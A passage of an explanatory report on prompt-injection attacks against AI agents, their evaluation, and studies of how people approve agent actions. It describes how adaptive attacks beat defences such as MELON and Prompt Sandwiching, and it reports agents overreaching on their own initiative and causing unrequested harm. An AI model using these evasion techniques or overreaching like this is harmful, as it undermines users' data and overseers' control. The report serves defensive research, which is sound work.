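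Still, a low error rate wouldn't settle the matter. Microsoft points out that one malicious post on a shared feed can reach many agents at once, so many may fail together. The six agencies add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that rules designed for human staff don't always suit agents. They also suggest dropping repetitive work that has little value instead of giving it to an agent or an employee.

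### How the advice has changed

China's advice to individuals became stricter in March. The alert of 10 March let people run OpenClaw if they secured it, but the guidelines of 22 March told them to keep it off their everyday work computers and away from sensitive personal data. Singapore's advice in May was still cautious after months of security fixes, but it applies to the open-source version of OpenClaw. Organisations may consider variants such as Nvidia's NemoClaw if they first verify that these meet their security requirements.

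Microsoft has moved towards letting agents share a computer with their users. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published on 2 June, announced an early preview of a feature that confines an agent's code to its own process and restricts the files and networks it can reach. This could eventually make a separate machine less necessary. The other half of the February advice would still apply, because a confined agent can still leak the employee's mail if she signs it in to her own account.

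The six agencies present their limits as temporary. They want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but they don't specify what test an agent must pass before handling sensitive work.

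## Do test results hold against attackers who adapt?

Developers publish attack success rates for their agents, and some of these rates are zero. A company deciding whether a zero justifies connecting an agent to its email needs to know who wrote the attacks and how hard they tried, because a rate measured against a fixed list of attacks applies only to that list. A real attacker can try a product, see which attacks fail and write new ones.

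### How a test works

Many tests follow the design of AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank, each with its own tools. Every test case combines a legitimate user task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. The tester hides the attack in data that the agent will read while working on the user task.

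Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the tester adds an instruction to the file to transfer money to another account. The agent's tool calls change the state of the simulated bank, so software can check the outcome afterwards. If the agent paid the bill, it scores for utility. If it also sent money to the other account, the attack succeeded. Testers also run the same task without the attack to measure how much a defence reduces utility.

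Test results also depend on how the attack is worded. AgentDojo comes with a few hand-written templates that can carry any injection task, and many developers have tested their defences only against those. A defence can then look effective mainly because the templates are weak. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that AgentDojo's standard template succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any filter added to that model would appear to stop nearly every attack.

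### One model at 11% and 81%

In January 2025, CAISI published a test of new attacks on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI staff and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks for this model on a random part of the workspace tasks, then measured how well they worked on the rest.

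The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The team wrote the new attacks for the office workspace, but the attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the setting. The model is long out of date, but it didn't change between the two measurements. The success rate rose because the team had spent time developing better attacks.

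### Paying strangers to break agents

Competitions let many people spend time attacking agents. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs them, held one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 models carry out 44 harmful behaviours. They made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times.

That is about 3.4% of attempts, counting every participant's failures. The organisers then built a benchmark from the participants' attacks, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that it achieved success rates near 100% against every agent tested. The higher figure shows what an attacker can do with a collection of attacks that have already worked.

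*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition focused on indirect injection, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered ordinary tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. An attack counted only if it made the agent take a particular harmful action and kept the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Software usually checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

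Every one of the 13 models failed at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). The difference is large enough to matter to a buyer, and the models' reputations can't explain it because the organisers hid their names from participants. Still, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

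Several features of the design affect how to read these rates, and they don't all push the same way:

- Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind.
- Each attack was a single planted text, and the agent had one turn to respond. Nobody could wear an agent down over a long exchange.
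- An attack that the agent carried out but then mentioned to the user usually counted as a failure. Models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1 to 3% of cases, so the agents did harm more often than Opus 4.5's 0.5% suggests.
- Most models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition. If a model had only a few weaknesses that people could find, this growth should have slowed as participants used them up, but it didn't, even for the strongest models.

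Dziemian and colleagues also tested 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats a strong model is therefore likely to work on many others. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. A single participant contributed all of its versions.

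CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reaches the same conclusion about differences between models. It adds that in a separate CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek's models were more easily tricked than leading American ones into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

Developers' own figures depend on the attacker in the same way. In its browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards, 16 times the model's rate in the competition. Both rates are correct, but the competition's includes thousands of tries by people who were still learning, whereas Anthropic's attacker started from what had worked before.

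### Twelve defences that attackers beat

Most of these results concern models on their own. Reported attack success rates against defences added to a model had often been close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve of these defences, some of which protect against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

The researchers' automated attackers repeatedly generate attacks, score how close each came to succeeding, and use the best ones to write more. Against each defence, the researchers used whichever method seemed most likely to beat it, with plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

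| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ, Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% each |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
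| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |

Fixed attacks had given a very different picture. They succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost nothing. (Its figure in the table is the accuracy with which the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.)

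The successful attacks show why the defences failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on it. The attack presented its goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could fulfil that request, so repeating the request did not discourage the agent from taking that step. MELON runs the agent a second time with only the task of summarising what its tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An attacker who knew this added a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the attack's instructions, so the second run did not repeat the tool calls and MELON raised no alarm.

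On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. So a developer who tests only with automated attacks will probably miss some vulnerabilities, which matches Anthropic's experience with its own experts.

It is debatable how far these results apply to current products. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their attacks on detectors could see the detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't. They defend this as standard practice in security, where a test should measure the defence rather than the attacker's resources. The results are a good reason not to treat a defence as a guarantee, but a company deciding whether to install a filter also needs to know what resources an attack requires. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

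The result also does little to discredit two of the main approaches, limiting the agent and training the model. None of the twelve defences limits the agent in the way CaMeL does, and the trained models in the table learned mainly from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, the only training that gave real robustness searched for new attacks while the model learned, which is closer to what OpenAI describes doing. The paper is therefore strong evidence against published attack success rates near zero, but much weaker evidence against training itself.

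### What a cheap attacker can do

Ma and colleagues removed most of the attacker's advantages. Their program, AutoDojo, can't inspect the model, the defence or their internal scores, and receives only the success rate of each planted text. A separate language model reviews the best attempts so far, guesses what kind of defence is in use and writes a new version. The process is limited to six rounds. Each text must work across several different user requests, because a real attacker who leaves a hotel review doesn't know who will read it or why.

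Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, this was enough to change the results for most defences that had looked strong.

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 71% of the time in one study and 28% in the other. The studies used different agents, tasks and attackers, and the stronger attacker could watch the detector's score. "Adaptive" covers a wide range of effort, so a success rate means little without a description of what the attacker could see and how many tries it had. The rate also depends on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo raised the success rate against PIGuard only from 0.0% to 4.6%.

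The defences that limit what an agent may do held up much better. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they left open. Some named the action and every detail, some left a detail such as an amount to be read from a file, and some left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. For that last group, attacks got past the three filters between 46 and 54% of the time. If the user asks the agent to follow a list, an attacker can add an item that doesn't have to look like an attack. Attacks got past Progent, DRIFT and ROPE at most 11% of the time for every kind of request.

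Four of AutoDojo's six creators also built ROPE, so their favourable result for it needs independent confirmation. The result for CaMeL and ROPE isn't surprising, though, because AutoDojo only rewords attacks, and correct rules about where a value came from don't depend on wording. An attacker adapting to these systems would look for a mistake in the rules or an overlooked route, such as Salesforce's expired domain. AutoDojo doesn't test attacks of that kind.

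Defences often reduced the number of tasks agents completed. PIGuard and ProtectAI prevented agents from completing between a quarter and a half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. DRIFT cut Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it lowered completion rates more than any other defence on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered them by at most 7 percentage points.

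### Whether better models solve the problem

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether more capable models are automatically harder to manipulate, in which case buyers could simply wait for them. It gave 19 models long tasks at a computer's command line, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. The study combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks, hidden in files, file names, settings, archives and program output. This produced 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 of them with no defence.

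Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average according to a language model that read the record, and in 15.4% according to software that looked for traces such as a stolen file. The researchers checked the language model against human reviewers and found that it tended to miss successful attacks, so 19.6% may be too low.

Capability gave little protection by itself. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as part of the job. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so many users would have had their task completed even though the attack succeeded. Across models, scores on a general knowledge test were only weakly related to resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak relation in the competition and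 concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, but it isn't an exception. Nguyen and colleagues explain that many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, which gave the agent less time to be fooled. The same model's rate was 11.4% in the software check.

INFUSE doesn't adapt its attacks to each model, so its success rates are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound. The same limitation applies to its most encouraging result, in which adding explicit warnings about injections to the prompt cut the success rate of a set of particularly effective attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adaptive attackers beat defences that rely on extra prompt wording more than 95% of the time. The warning is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but an attacker who knew about it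 would probably succeed more than 14.3% of the time.

The software around the model also changed the results. Nguyen and colleagues first used a simple harness with one tool. When they repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 102 succeeded again. Part of that drop may be chance, because an attack that works once doesn't always work again, even on the same system. Still, a company that chooses a model by its place in such a ranking should test it in the product it plans to use.

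### Long documents

Most benchmarks use short texts, but agents often read long ones. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on academic papers, CVs, code changes and email threads that were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. Three of the defences had allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but in this test attacks succeeded 45% of the time against PromptLocate, 78% against the small version of Meta SecAlign and 91% against SecInfer.

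Length may not be the whole reason, because the comparison mixes longer documents with a stronger attack. Liu and colleagues write that they used the same attack for every benchmark in this comparison, but their figures for long documents match the averages for a different attack, in which the text is presented as coming from someone in authority, such as the organisers of a conference. (The text of the paper gives 74% for PromptLocate, but its tables give 45%.) The tests also involved no tools; the model read one document and wrote a review, a summary or a decision.

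The claim of authority worked even on a recent model. GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred answer 61% of the time on average, compared with 8% when the document contained no attack. On long texts, most detectors either missed nearly every attack or flagged nearly every harmless document. Data Sentinel flagged every harmless academic paper.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare two whole products, Claude Code and Codex, in the versions available on 17 July 2026, and published the results when it made auto mode the default. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with goals such as stealing data, committing fraud or obtaining passwords, and ran each one ten times.

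| Product and mode | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% each |
| Claude Code without permission checks | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex with Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex with Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The second row shows that the models resisted almost every attempt even without auto mode, although the announcement presents the zero as a result for auto mode. If three models each faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is 2 successes in 2,160, and a reviewer that never blocked anything would still have about a one in seven chance of finishing with none. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about the Claude models but very little about what auto mode adds to them. Codex's reviewer had many more successful attacks to stop, and successes fell from 137 in 720 to 42.

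Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't part of the comparison. This could count against Claude, since attacks often carry over to related models. It could also favour Claude if Anthropic had trained the newer models to resist whatever had worked on the older one. In the competition data, attacks that beat a robust model usually worked better on less robust ones, so GPT-5.6 Sol's higher rate is consistent with a real difference between the models. But nobody in this test adapted an attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or either reviewer, and adapted attacks can succeed far more often. In CAISI's test, the success rate against Sonnet rose from 11% to 81% when the attacks were adapted to it.

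The comparison has other limits. Trajectory Labs supplied its own connection to the browser, so the safeguards in each company's browser extension were not tested. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them.

A second exercise in the same announcement comes closer to an adaptive test of auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the old one would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to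 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

### What a zero allows

A test with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

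*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and the ten runs of a scenario are not independent, because a model that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it every time. In the extreme case, where each scenario either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, so *n* is 72 and the limit is about 4.1%. The actual limit is somewhere between these two figures, and a reader can't tell where without the results for each scenario.

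*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) at least reports such a limit alongside its zero. It tested agents that manage computer networks, using ordinary software to check each risky change against an approval record. The software let through none of 240 attacks, with an upper limit of 1.58%. The 240 cases are 80 scenarios on three small models, so the same objection applies to the count. But the main evidence here is the software's design. It doesn't use the attacker's text to determine whether a change has approval, so better wording can't help as long as nobody tampers with the approval record. No such argument is available for a trained model, so the count is the only evidence.

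The difference between 0.4% and 4.1% grows when an attacker can try again. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 33% at 0.4% per attempt, 63% at 1%, and 98% at 4.1%. An attacker who sends one message to a million agents cares about the rate per attempt, while an attacker who wants a particular company's contracts cares about whether any attempt will work.

Real attempts aren't independent, so repeating one attack is less effective than the formula suggests. CAISI ran attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If every attempt had had the same 57% chance, at least one success would have been practically certain, so some attacks must have kept failing when repeated. But attackers can change their attacks instead. The participants in the competitions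 did so after each failure, and they kept succeeding at about the same rate.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would pit the whole product, including its reviewer and usual tools, against attackers who know how it works and can adapt their attacks. The attackers should include both people and programs, since each finds weaknesses the other misses, and testers should report how long the attackers had and what they could see. None of the studies above does all of this for a current product.

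The test would also need many more scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one scenario in a thousand can be broken, a tester needs to run about 3,000 different scenarios without a single successful attack. Repeating the same 72 scenarios more often would not show this. The scenarios should resemble what users ask for, including vague requests, where filters did worst. The tester should publish the result for each scenario, the attack success rate after many attempts and the share of ordinary work the agent still completes. Someone other than the developer should pay for the test and repeat it when the model or the reviewer changes.

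In tests of designs such as CaMeL and ROPE, attackers should target the policies instead of the wording. The proofs for these designs assume that the policies are right, so it would be useful to measure how often experts get around policies that an ordinary company wrote.

Even then, the test could prove that a defence is broken but not that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". But if well-paid attackers with months to work failed, that would be much better evidence than a zero success rate for attacks written for another model. It would also let a company estimate what breaking its agent would cost.

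## Can people configure and supervise agents?

People often have to limit an agent's access and approve its actions. Since late 2025, several studies have measured how well people do this, and the results depend heavily on what a person has to judge and how often.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic published the largest of these studies in August 2026, when it made auto mode, its automatic review, the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

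The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 commands that automatic review allowed.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

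If a company had used both checks and run a command only when both allowed it, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for automatic review alone. To stop those six additional commands, a person would have had to answer every prompt in every session. People blocked nearly 15% of the commands that automatic review blocked, but only about 5% of the ones it missed, where a second check would have been most useful. The two checks apparently tend to miss the same commands.

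The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. Automatic review's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved so many dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

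The study has several limits. Anthropic commissioned it and sells the product that did better. The vendor's testers worked on a test project where nothing was at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who could lose her own work, though people who know they're being evaluated may take more care than usual. The published results cover only the dangerous commands, so they don't show how much harmless work each check would have held up. These limits probably don't reverse such a large gap, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of what an experienced engineer would catch on a live system. Automatic review also misses some attacks, so it can't be the only protection.

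### What users do with prompts and rules

Records of ordinary use also suggest that people pay little attention to individual commands. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but the rejection rate still shows that many users read what the agent proposes when it describes the work as a whole.

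Many users also write rules that stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The announcement doesn't specify whether these percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with an over-broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

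These rules reflect poor configuration more than inattention. Someone who allows every Python command probably wants to stop the prompts about her own project's scripts, and she can't see from the rule how much else it covers. The owners who exposed their OpenClaw control pages to the internet made a similar mistake while trying to reach their assistant from a phone.

Approval prompts can be as hard to interpret as rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a real decision (a few reports involve both). For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever code the file contains.

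Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode.

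This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag a session for an attempted action that auto mode blocked, that session adds to the auto mode total without adding any harm, which makes its percentage look better.

### How working developers review agents

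Approval habits also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code.

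Better code could also explain the rise, since the agents received updates during the seven-month study, and a reviewer who sees fewer faults has less to comment on. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. They consider habit more likely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

Developers themselves describe the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose more than one answer:

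- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.
- 33.6% skim them.
- 20.6% approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Few people like to admit that they click without reading, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower than these self-reports suggest. One interviewee admitted that they would read nothing if a deadline were three hours away. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Some people may also not know how careful they are. A study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users can describe lapses in their oversight afterwards but may not notice them as they happen.

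Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer can inspect every line the agent writes and still miss that it read a password file, because reading a file leaves no trace in the code.

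Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Knowing about these problems is unlikely to make people careless. People who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. The result is evidence against relying on warnings and training to make people read approval prompts.

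Developers may have little attention left for prompts. In the same survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding task was understanding code they hadn't written.

### People without a software background

In Yan's study of August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting mail, travelling to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The assistant proposed all 18 on its own initiative, without an attacker's influence.

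Each participant used one of three designs. The first required the participant to approve every action. In the second, a model allowed the actions that seemed to fit the request and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person |
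|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automatic review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the user's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

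The 53.9% for automatic review measures human judgement, just as the 59.6% does. The model could only allow an action or pass it on, and it correctly passed on all seven overreach actions. The participants then approved 46% of what it had flagged. The figure doesn't measure how well a reviewer that can refuse actions, such as Claude Code's, would have done.

The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants set 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. This group faced 245 overreach actions. The "ask" rules turned 199 of these into prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

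Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the day's tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known what the assistant would try to do that day, and "ask" looks prudent to anyone who is unsure. The drawback is that by the time the prompt appears, the assistant has already proposed something, and refusing takes a little effort.

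This group approved 67% of its overreach prompts, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action, and the reason is unclear. The prompts weren't quite comparable, because people with "never" rules, probably the most cautious, had already removed some of theirs. Participants may also have felt that their rules were protecting them. Ratings of control were high in all three designs, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a user is in control.

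Some of these approvals may have been what the participants wanted. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which was outside the task but hardly harmful. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. But preference doesn't explain all the approvals. In the group with rules, 56 of the prompts were for actions that the participant had earlier said an assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

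### Why people did better in the simulated day

People blocked 59.6% of the overreach in Yan's study when they approved every action, but only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Different people judged different actions, so the two figures don't measure the same skill. The conditions were also much easier in Yan's study:

- Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so a participant soon learned that the assistant would propose things she hadn't asked for. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones.
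- The whole session had at most 18 prompts, and supervising was the participant's only job. The testers had coding work to do.
- Each prompt described the consequence in plain words, such as "Read your recent bank transactions". The testers had to work out the consequence from a command.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the information shown in an approval prompt. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

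Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
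| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth prompt would tell the user directly that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. Everything in it is also in the log, but the reader doesn't have to connect the steps herself. With only 20 people per prompt, the fourth prompt's advantage over the third could be chance (the adjusted difference is 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 worse). The fall from 55% to about 30% or less, as people received more of the facts, is much larger.

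But better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short description. Few people would spend an hour a day on this, so informative prompts are practical only when there are few of them. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests when every other request was malicious. Hossain and colleagues expect that where violations are rare, the main risk will be people approving requests out of habit.

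The prompt also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a record that the agent couldn't influence, but people often depend on the agent's own account. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had already compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, although 75.3% had felt confident they could recognise the risks of AI. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive than others, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. The warnings that worked interrupted the user and were easy to check.

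### Deciding which data a task needs

An employee who connects an assistant to her accounts must also decide what information it may pass to other services. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each request, participants decided whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool and whether it should remember their decision. A quarter of these questions involved data that the task didn't need.

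The researchers asked participants about privacy concerns at the start and warned them at every decision that the assistant might collect too much, both of which encouraged caution. Even so, nobody made the right decision about every item, and only 18.7% were right about at least 90% of them. Sharing too much was much more common than sharing too little.

Participants' mistakes depended on what they believed the task required. They shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary. An attacker who can make a request for data look like part of the task would therefore often fool the user as well as the agent.

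People were much better at recognising sensitive data. They withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases and a child's name in 65%, even when the task needed it. But they shared the name of their company's online workspace in 89% of cases where it wasn't needed, perhaps because it sounds harmless and they weren't sure what it was for. They seem to have judged how private the information was instead of whether the tool needed it, which they often couldn't tell.

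Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest letting software learn each person's preferences and answer for them. Their model's predictions matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time among its more confident predictions. But a model that learns from someone who shares too much could learn to do the same. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline more than a preference.

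### What people can reasonably do

People seem able to judge whether an agent has understood them, since they can compare its plan with what they want without knowing anything about commands. They reject many plans. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had also intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command.

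People can also name things that an agent should never touch. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out full control of the computer. People are less reliable at judging which permissions could let someone steal their data. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. That protects files from deletion, but an agent that can read a contract and also send mail can still leak the contract.

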